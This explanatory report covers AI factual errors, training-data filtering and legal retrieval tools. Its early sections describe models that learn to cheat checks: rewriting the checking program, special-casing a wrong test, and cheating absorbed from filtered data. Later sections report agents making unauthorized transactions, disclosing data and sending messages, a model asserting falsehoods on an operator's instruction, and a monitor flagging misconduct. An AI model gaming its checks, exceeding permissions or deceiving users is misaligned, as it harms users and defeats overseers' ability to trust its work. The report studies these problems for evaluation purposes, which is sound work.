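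The researchers collected about 16,000 example solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. Developers often filter examples this way. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and a successful cheat also passes the check. About 1.2% of the examples they kept, or fewer than 200, were cheats. They trained other models on these examples and then used reinforcement learning to reward those models for passing the check.

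The models almost never cheated after the first stage. During reinforcement learning, several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96.3% of puzzles. It nearly always did so by rewriting the checking program, a method it had learned from the examples. The cheating carried over to HumanEval, an ordinary programming test. Among solutions that passed the tests visible to the model, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%.

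The researchers then removed every cheat from the examples and repeated the training. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. This is strong evidence for cleaning data, because a few bad examples did a lot of damage and removing them prevented it.

Other results in the same paper limit that conclusion. Two of the eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning without training on any of the examples, and one of them cheated on about 60% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, even after training on the contaminated set. The successful filter also relied on a check of whether each puzzle had really been solved. Software can do this check for arithmetic, but no existing program can do the same for a legal memo.

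Changing the training also worked. A penalty for cheating during reinforcement learning kept the cheating rate below 20% while the model continued to improve at the puzzles. The penalty requires only software that detects an altered file. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles with far worse examples, 10% of which were cheats. Its method trains a second model to distinguish the first model's solutions from the examples. The first model is rewarded both for passing the check and for producing solutions that resemble the examples. Cheating rose briefly, then fell almost to zero. The researchers suspect that once cheating became common, the second model began to treat it as a sign of the first model's work. They don't claim that the method will always prevent cheating.

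Better training data for the software that grades a model may not stop the model from exploiting that grader. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers found ways a model had exploited its grader. They used answers the model had generated during training to build about 15,000 pairs of examples that targeted these exploits. They then retrained the grader on these pairs and its roughly 30,000 original examples. The model still learned to exploit the retrained grader. Its scores from the grader kept rising, while its scores on a separate test rose and then fell.

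### What a filter on answers leaves behind

A model can learn to cheat from a dataset even after every cheating example has been filtered out. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program had to treat the wrong one as a special case. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat in this way, and it did so 28% of the time. They discarded all the cheating solutions, first using a model as a judge and then reading examples themselves. They then deleted the instruction to cheat and trained the model on the remaining honest solutions.

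The model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Ordinary training on cheating solutions, with the instruction left in, increased cheating only slightly more. When the researchers left the instruction in and trained on honest solutions, the model cheated less often.

The most likely cause is the reasoning before each solution. The solutions were honest, but half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. One passage discussed working around the wrong test but ended with the correct method. Without the instruction, the training examples taught the model to think about the tests unprompted.

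Azarbal and colleagues considered two other explanations. The judge might have missed some cheats, but the final set had only 146 examples, and the researchers found and removed just two or three it had overlooked. The examples might also have carried a hidden signal that only the same model could pick up, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on them. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in two models that had cheated a lot to begin with, but all three cheated more than they did after ordinary training. Such a signal therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training on the solutions without the reasoning would be a more direct test, and the researchers agreed it would be worth running.

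The effect comes from one kind of programming task, and the researchers don't think it explains why leading models cheat today. It resembles Atmakuru and Goyal's result about false claims. In both experiments, somebody checked only the final answers, and the model learned from the unchecked text before them.

A document can change a model's behavior without containing any example of that behavior. Anthropic further trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it, and the models' rate of cheating changed. A filter that looks for cheating solutions would keep all of these documents. Most of the change came within about the first 59 million tokens. That is an unusually large amount of such text, so a few news articles about cheating might have no effect.

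In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested for a hidden signal more directly. They told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it write many paraphrases of each of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and software removed any with telltale words. The researchers then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and asked it in various ways to name its favorite animal.

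It chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model with no such instruction. The difference was 18.1 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins. For eagles, the difference was 11.1 points with unrelated sentences and 12.8 with insulting ones. The differences for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the one for owls could have been due to chance.

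Subtle changes in meaning that got past the filter seem too rare to explain the result. A stricter check found that the dolphin-loving model had softened or reversed an insult in about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases. Frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain it either, because neutral paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect.

A fondness for dolphins is harmless, and Gisler and colleagues didn't test whether a model could pass on a bias toward one drug or investment fund. They also used the same model to write the training text and to learn from it. Developers who train on model-written text often use different models, as SYNTH's developers did, and the evidence that biases pass between different models is mixed. When the models are the same, the developer needs to read the training text and also know which model wrote it, what instructions that model had, and how it behaves.

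### Rules that depend on the case

In all these experiments, the conduct was bad no matter who asked. But many rules in law, medicine and finance, such as the rule on recommending a fund, depend on the customer, the place or the date. If an answer is right for one customer and wrong for another, neither keeping nor deleting the training document it came from can be right for both.

Florida, for example, cut its deadline for negligence lawsuits from four years to two in March 2023, but only for claims that arose after the change. Someone hurt in a car crash in January 2023 generally has until January 2027 to sue, while someone hurt in April 2023 had only until April 2025. In December 2026, a page describing the four-year limit looks out of date but is still correct for the person hurt in January. New York's usual limit for such an injury is three years, so a correct page about New York could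 also mislead a client in Florida.

Suppose 10% of a Florida law firm's clients were hurt before the state cut its time limit for negligence suits from four years to two. A model that always answers "two years" is wrong for those 10%, and one that always answers "four years" is wrong for the other 90%. A model that ignores the date of the accident can't get its error rate below 10%, however accurate its training text. To do better, it has to get the date from the client or the case file and apply the right limit.

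Training text can still help. Adding or keeping a page that explains both limits and when each applies could teach the model to ask for the date of the injury. But training text can't supply that date, a broker's knowledge of a customer's income, or a refund policy that a company adopted last week. Deleting every page about the four-year limit would remove the right answer for the client hurt in January 2023, while keeping those pages would leave the model able to give the same answer, wrongly, to the client hurt in April.

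## How often current models still err

Many of the experiments so far used small or old models, because outside researchers can't retrain a commercial one. Developers and independent testers publish error rates for the models people use in late 2026. These rates range from under 1% to over 50%, and much of the spread comes from differences in what the testers counted.

### Factual questions answered from memory

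*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely quoted test of the same name for the testing company Artificial Analysis. The test measures what models know without search tools, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and business. Models are not penalized for declining to answer.

Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported on a result for a Google model that was still unreleased in mid-November. The 4.2% was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. Voss presents it as the share of factual questions on which the model hallucinates, which would mean about four false answers per 100 questions. The true number is smaller, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate this way:

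hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

Right answers are missing from the denominator, so a model that knows a great deal can still have a high rate.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has the best accuracy on the test (79%) and the best net score (67) at its highest effort setting. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It answered the other 9% partly or not at all, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%.

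According to Voss, Carbon's accuracy is at least 45%. It can't be much above 65%, because Carbon's net score would then have been among the top three, all of which belong to Fable 5.2. The table shows both ends of this estimated range.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45 are right | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 65 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 45 | 65 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
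| Partly right or not attempted | 9 | 52.7 | 33.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

So Carbon answers about 2% of all the questions wrongly and leaves at least a third without a full answer. Whether that is better than Fable 5.2 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.2 scores 67 and Carbon scores at most 64. If a wrong answer does four times that much harm, Fable 5.2 scores 31 and Carbon scores between 36 and 59.

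A model can have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current page, 8%. In June, Artificial Analysis listed an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%.

Models have improved quickly on this test. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis put the best accuracy at 57%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate at 17%. The later gains came on harder questions, because the October version dropped those that most models could already answer. GPT-5.5 also guessed often; *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a programmer's June post on arrowtsx.dev, gives its hallucination rate as 86%. If that figure and the 57% are for the same setting, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly, three times Fable 5.2's share.

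*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts, shows how much declining to answer can reduce hallucination. Two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described the subject correctly in 38.8% of responses, but Llama hallucinated in 30% and Gemma in 58.7%. Nearly all of that gap arose because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions, which limited their usefulness.

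Developers can change how readily a model answers from one version to the next. Anthropic found that, on questions answered without outside sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower.

Models also make errors on easy questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind published in December 2026 to measure the share of easy questions that models answer correctly every time. A competitor's model got the best score, 92.4%. Such a score can look alarmingly low compared with a model's usual accuracy. If a test repeats each question 100 times, a model that answers wrongly once in 1,000 tries will make at least one error on about 10% of the questions. A user who asks once would hardly notice such errors, but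 a company that sends the same question to a model thousands of times a day would.

### What the developers publish

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, an older model, on prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, and a second model with web access checked the answers for factual errors. According to Aigazine, OpenAI reported that 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. The second rate is more relevant to users because they read whole answers.

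OpenAI's more recent factuality tests are better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often one errs. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, checking whether Astra made any error at all and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the settings where it reasons least. OpenAI warns that error rates on this set are much higher than in ordinary use because the set consists of conversations in which an earlier model had already erred.

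A newer version, GPT-6.2, came out in November. The Chinese news article *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (凤凰网, 2026) contrasts its strong official scores with developers' complaints, including that it hallucinates more.

In *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, Werth criticizes Google for withholding a figure that its competitors publish in some form. A Google spokesperson told Mashable that the company takes "a rigorous approach" to measuring traits such as helpfulness, tone and sycophancy, but didn't give a hallucination rate.

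Google publishes its own factuality test, FACTS, which combines four tasks: answering from memory, with search, from a supplied document, and about images. In the results Google DeepMind (2025) released last December, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%. Its error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search task and 35% lower on the memory task. The overall score is hard to use, though, because a hospital that only wants summaries of its own documents doesn't need to know how well a model answers questions about images.

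### Questions about things that don't exist

Outside researchers have tested the Google model that Werth asked about. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, measured how often models describe things that don't exist. They split real terms and names into parts and recombined them to make up new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which left 62,411.

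The models had no search tools, and the only correct response was to decline or say that the thing seemed not to exist. The hallucination rate is therefore the share of questions on which the model did neither. Another model judged the responses and agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 120. The table gives results for two recent Gemini models on smaller subsets of the invented things.

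| Question | Invented terms: Gemini 3.5 Flash | Invented terms: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Invented names: Gemini 3.5 Flash | Invented names: Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 6.8% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| What does it mean? | 37.0% | 41.6% | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| When did it originate or happen? | 7.0% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| Where did it originate or happen? | 19.2% | 27.1% | 21.6% | 27.7% |

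The models did best when the wording of the question left open whether the thing existed. When the wording implied that it did, they often answered as if it were real. The newer model did worse in seven of the eight comparisons, so a later version is not necessarily more cautious.

The figures for the meaning of terms are probably too harsh. For the invented term "levamisole dermatitis", a doctor could work out a sensible meaning, because levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflamed skin, but a model that gives this meaning without a caveat counts as hallucinating. The rates for dates and places are harder to excuse. Based on a web search, 4.6% of the inventions the researchers rechecked may be real, but removing those didn't change the findings.

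Jung and Gonen found that the rate at which a model abstained when asked about invented things correlated strongly with its rate for rare real things (0.78) and only weakly with its rate for common ones (0.31). This supports using invented things as a substitute for rare drugs or obscure legal terms. It doesn't show how often models' answers about rare things are wrong, because a confident answer about a real drug may be correct.

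Specialized models gave mixed results on invented terms from their own fields. All of these models are small, and the rates are averages over the four questions.

| Field | General model | Specialized model built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

Refusals can also contain false information. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses that counted as abstentions and found it in 11 of them. One response to a question about the train crash expressed doubt that it had happened, then described a different Delta incident that was also made up.

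### Summaries of hospital records

In hospitals, models mostly work from a patient's record, so the usual error is a statement that the record doesn't support. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 preprint on a summarizing tool in Epic's hospital records software. The researchers collected 706 summaries from a group of seven hospitals and built an automatic detector that splits each summary into single facts and checks them. The detector flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in 671 summaries as hallucinated.

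The "twelve percent of time" in the headline is therefore the share of facts that were flagged. Summaries averaged about 60 facts, so about seven per summary were flagged. If these were spread at all evenly, nearly every summary had at least one.

The weak point is the detector, which agreed with doctors on 96.95% of facts in a check that covered only 295 facts from five summaries. If it disagrees with doctors equally often elsewhere, the true error rate could be anywhere from 8.7% (if every disagreement is a false alarm) to 14.8% (if every one is a missed error). Five summaries are also too few to show how well the detector works on unusual patients.

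The rate doesn't distinguish serious errors from harmless ones. An invented prescription for a blood thinner and a wrong date for an old X-ray each count as one error, though only the first is likely to hurt anyone. A hospital deciding whether to use the tool would want doctors to grade a sample of the flagged facts by how much harm they could cause.

A detector that checks only what the summary contains can't find omissions. The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the patient's available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another, so a good summary could rest on a few of them, and Yesil Science may be unfair to call this cherry-picking. But if an allergy is recorded only in a note that the tool didn't use, the summary can't mention it. The tool was also inconsistent. The researchers compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

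Almost all the clinicians surveyed found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little verification. That share seems high given about seven flagged facts per summary, though Yesil Science reads it as a sign of distrust.

A new model can make fewer factual errors than its predecessor but leave out more important information. OpenAI's HealthBench scores answers to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by doctors, so answers lose points for omitting important details. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, scored 53.2, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, even after an adjustment for length. Its answers were about 45% shorter, and OpenAI says they covered fewer of the details the doctors had listed. But GPT-6 Sol made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations that users had flagged.

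### Financial work

Figures for finance are harder to interpret. A comment on Hacker News' *System Card* quotes Finance Agent scores from Anthropic's June 2026 document. The test covers a financial analyst's tasks, such as finding figures in company filings. Claude Fable 5 scored 56.31% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 57.86%. These scores are weak evidence because they are quoted second-hand, and both models have since been replaced.

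Even an exact score of 56% wouldn't mean that 44% of the answers contained falsehoods, because a model can also fail such a task by stopping early, using the wrong quarter's accounts or making an arithmetic error. Some tests treat false statements differently from other failures. In Artificial Analysis's version of a legal-work test from the company Harvey, a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination.

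The nearest published figure for advice to customers covers medicine, law and finance together. Peters, in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in those fields. A bank can't use that number to set a checking budget, because it doesn't give either model's error rate. If the old model got 10% of its claims wrong, the new one gets 4.75% wrong, and if the old rate was 1%, the new one is just under 0.5%.

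### Breaking a written rule

The most useful recent figures on non-compliance come from OpenAI's tests of models that act on a user's behalf. The models worked in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each could be completed safely. In one version, the model also received a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase.

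| Share of tests with a bad outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosed improperly | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model and a small one to Astra, which behaved better than the older model even without it. With the policy, Astra still made an unauthorized transaction in 4.3% of the relevant tests. The tests were designed to provoke mistakes, so a company shouldn't expect the same rate in ordinary use. But writing a rule into a model's instructions doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

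OpenAI also estimated how often its models misbehave in more ordinary work. It replayed 50,319 of its staff's programming tasks with GPT-6 Sol and used a monitoring model to look for misconduct. The monitor found minor problems, such as ignored instructions and hidden uncertainty, in 14.8% of tasks (about one in seven), down from 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found serious problems in 42 tasks (0.083%, or about one in 1,200), down from 66. The measured rate of rule-breaking therefore depends heavily on how serious a problem must be to count.

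Models can also make false statements because they follow instructions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow an operator's instruction to assert something it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. Such an answer would pass a test of obedience but fail a test of honesty.

None of these tests covers accurate but unlawful advice, like the advice the broker's chatbot gave. To measure how often models give such advice, a tester would have to supply a customer's details and the applicable rule, and have someone who knows the rule grade the answer.

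### Why the rates can't be ranked

Ranking all these percentages in one table would be misleading, because the same model's error rate can vary widely with the task. Voss gives the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, as 3.3% when it summarizes a short document. On PhantomBench, its rate was also 3.3% when the researchers asked whether invented terms existed, but 33.2% when they asked what the terms meant and 40.3% when they asked where invented events and other named things were located.

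The error rates also have different denominators. Artificial Analysis excludes correct answers from its denominator, OpenAI has used claims, responses and tasks, and the hospital study used facts within summaries. PhantomBench contains only questions that a model should decline to answer, so a model that always refused would get a perfect score. The rates also depend on which cases are included. OpenAI chose conversations that had already gone wrong, while a hospital sees whichever patients arrive.

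Some widely quoted numbers have no denominator. Voss cites a public tracker that had listed 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI in either year, so the rate per filing could have fallen even though the count rose eightfold.

These figures also can't show how much filtering helps. OpenAI's very short description of Astra's training data mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering process that, among other things, reduces personal information. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about Claude Fable 5, lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. Models with different error rates may have had different filters, but they also differ in size, post-training and how long they reason before answering.

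Comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't solve this, because developers change many things at once. OpenAI credits Astra's better conduct to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't say how much each contributed. Error rates can also change substantially when the training data stays the same, as when the written policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's bad outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. To isolate the effect of a filter, a developer would have to train the same large model with and without it, as researchers have done with much smaller ones.

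## How far retrieved sources reduce errors

Some of the highest error rates for current models come from tests that allow no search tools, so one remedy is to give the model the documents it needs. Retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, means fetching documents when someone asks a question and instructing the model to answer from them. Legal publishers have sold it to lawyers since 2023, and at first they promised it would nearly eliminate hallucination. Law is a hard test for the method because a source can be genuine and well written but no longer valid.

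### One question, step by step

Suppose a lawyer asks how long a client has to sue over a car crash in Florida in January 2023. The state's old four-year limit still applies, not the newer two-year one. A retrieval tool takes several steps to answer, and each can fail in a different way. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) documents many such failures in three commercial tools.

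Before anyone asks a question, the tool's developer splits statutes, court decisions and articles into passages. Software then indexes each passage, often as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tool can't find a document that the developer left out. One of the three products, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, searched only articles by the company's own lawyers, so it often had no answer. Splitting can also separate Florida's two-year limit from the rule about which crashes it covers.

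The tool then searches for passages that resemble the question, but a passage with similar wording may not be legally relevant. When LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI was asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When asked about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real opinion by another judge in a case where one party was named Luther.

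Next, the tool ranks the passages and keeps the best few. A New York page about that state's three-year limit might match the lawyer's wording better than the Florida statute does. Overruled decisions can also rank highly, since overruling a decision doesn't change its text. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, stated an exception from a Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. The answer gave no citation for the exception. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software used overruled cases but hid the citations to them, which would make these unreliable statements harder to check.

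The tool places the passages it has selected in the prompt along with the question. If it includes only part of a document, it may leave out the sentence needed to answer the question. Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about tax court deadlines. The researchers couldn't tell whether the excerpt lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it.

The model can misread even the right passage. It might find Florida's two-year limit, overlook the date of the crash and wrongly answer that the lawyer's client is too late to sue. AI-Assisted Research reported that a court had recognized users' intellectual property rights in things they made in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited described what the game's owner had announced.

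Finally, the tool attaches citations, which may be real but not support the claim. Lexis+ AI described an old rule on searching cars as still valid and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overruled it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported the same problem with both companies' tools, which often cited cases that did not support the stated principle. Checking only that a source exists would miss most of these errors. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal tools should check whether the source supports the claim in the relevant place, on the relevant date and before the relevant court.

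### The Stanford test and the vendors' objections

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran their test in the spring of 2024. They registered 202 questions in advance so that they couldn't pick ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

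The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its key claims. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
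|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents. But when the two Thomson Reuters products did respond, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's, so much of their advantage came from answering fewer questions.

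The tools displayed the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could look for the likely causes of each hallucination. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. A better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI more. The Westlaw tool often retrieved useful documents but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

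The Westlaw tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers that long and made errors at its actual rate per word, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination instead of 17%. By this rough estimate, length explains about half the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

The first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI, and the vendors objected. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters complained that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes, and that the team should have tested AI-Assisted Research instead. The Stanford team replied that the company had refused several requests for access to that tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the team found that AI-Assisted Research hallucinated about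 twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

In a further reply, Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters said the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, and suggested that the study used types of questions that customers rarely ask. LexisNexis said its own data showed a much lower hallucination rate and that a version released in late April had fixed many of the problems. It stood by its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that each link leads to a real document, as a link to *People v. Lopez* would.

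The complaint about the questions is fair. Magesh and colleagues made them difficult on purpose and don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use. The figures of 90% and 42% are also closer than they look, because a quarter of the Westlaw answers were incomplete rather than false. But neither company's reply included questions and answers that an outsider could check. Both companies have since released newer products, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

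### Newer tests of legal tools

Independent tests are still rare, and each shows only how particular products did on particular tasks at one time (*From Process to Evidence*, 2026). The largest recent test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), covers tools that compare the laws of all 50 states. Westlaw and LexisNexis advertise that such tools do weeks of research in minutes. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance and took the correct answers from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile by hand.

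| Tool | Questions answered correctly | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best ordinary retrieval system from an earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA, a research tool from Stanford | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Of the two commercial products, Westlaw AI tended to present laws on related subjects as the answer. When asked which states can deduct overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, it wrongly listed 20 states, in some cases after misreading laws about child support. Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. It also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

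Some of the researchers had helped develop STARA, so the comparison isn't neutral. Westlaw AI also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the explanation that the other tools received. The answer key was incomplete too. When the researchers checked 181 apparent false alarms from STARA, they found that 135 were real laws that the government's lawyers had missed, which raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. They didn't fully recheck the other tools, but in a sample of 47 apparent false alarms from Westlaw AI, only 5 were correct. A better answer key would therefore not have helped Westlaw AI much, and it could have lowered the score of Lexis+ AI, which so often answered "no".

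STARA's results suggest that careful engineering can reduce these errors a lot. STARA keeps the structure of each legal code and gives the model definitions and cross-references alongside each passage. But it is slow, taking about 3.3 hours to cover 50 states for one question, or 50 minutes with tasks running in parallel. It also missed some rules on part-time work because a few states put them in regulations, and in this test it searched only statutes.

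Vals AI's *VLAIR* found a more favorable result when it tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025 on 200 questions from law firms. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, which could search the web. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). On source quality, the legal products averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%. This suggests that a specialist library improves citations more than it improves accuracy.

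These are average marks with partial credit, so 80% doesn't mean one answer in five was false. The lawyers also lost marks for short answers that left out expected details. Vendors had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, which probably favored products that did well. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't take part, and vLex, another large provider, withdrew. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions about more than one state's law.

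### A trial with law students

Lawyers don't usually file a tool's answer unchanged, so the work people produce with its help also matters. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomized trial of legal work done with a retrieval tool. Law students completed legal tasks with Vincent AI, vLex's retrieval tool, with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, or with no AI. Empirical Economics of AI's dataset listing, *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*, lists 127 students.

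| Measure | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of work, compared with no AI | significantly better | significantly better, with deeper analysis |
| Invented material, compared with no AI | no increase | no such assurance |

The tools raised productivity significantly in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%. At the same quality, a 50% gain means finishing in two-thirds of the time, and a 130% gain in a little under half. The gains were especially large for complex work such as drafting persuasive letters and analyzing complaints.

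The trial is good evidence that a retrieval tool can speed up legal work without adding made-up information. It doesn't prove that retrieval was the reason, because Vincent AI and o1-preview differed in more than their access to sources. The students could also have caught errors before handing in their work, and students in an experiment may check more carefully than a lawyer on a tight deadline. Both products date from 2024. vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access but did not fund the study.

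### When the right source is missing

A retrieval tool always returns the closest match, even when no passage answers the question, and the model should recognize when this happens. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this in October with excerpts from US court opinions. Each excerpt cited a case, and the model had to choose the holding (the court's decision on a point of law) for which the opinion cited it. Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of 5,314 questions and added the option "none of these" to every question.

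| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% |

Jev is a "decision model", which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It was the most cautious of the ten models, but it rejected about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. For a lawyer, a needless rejection means looking something up, while a wrong choice could end up in a brief.

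Gemini did best among the ordinary language models. Its results imply that it chose a wrong holding about 10% of the time when the right one was available, and almost four times as often when it wasn't. So a gap in the library makes a false answer more likely.

The ordinary models in the test were mostly small and cheap, and Demir used the lowest reasoning settings above none. Larger models with more time to reason might abstain more, although Demir cites earlier research that found training models to reason sometimes made them less likely to abstain. The substitute holdings were also deliberately similar to the originals, and a real search may return passages that are easier to reject.

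Products differ in how they respond when they can't find the right documents. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT failed to find them for eight questions. It typically reported the failure, then answered from memory, and sometimes earned partial marks. That may suit a lawyer who wants a starting point, but a hospital that has told its assistant to use only approved guidelines would consider it a breach of policy.

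### When the source contradicts the model's memory

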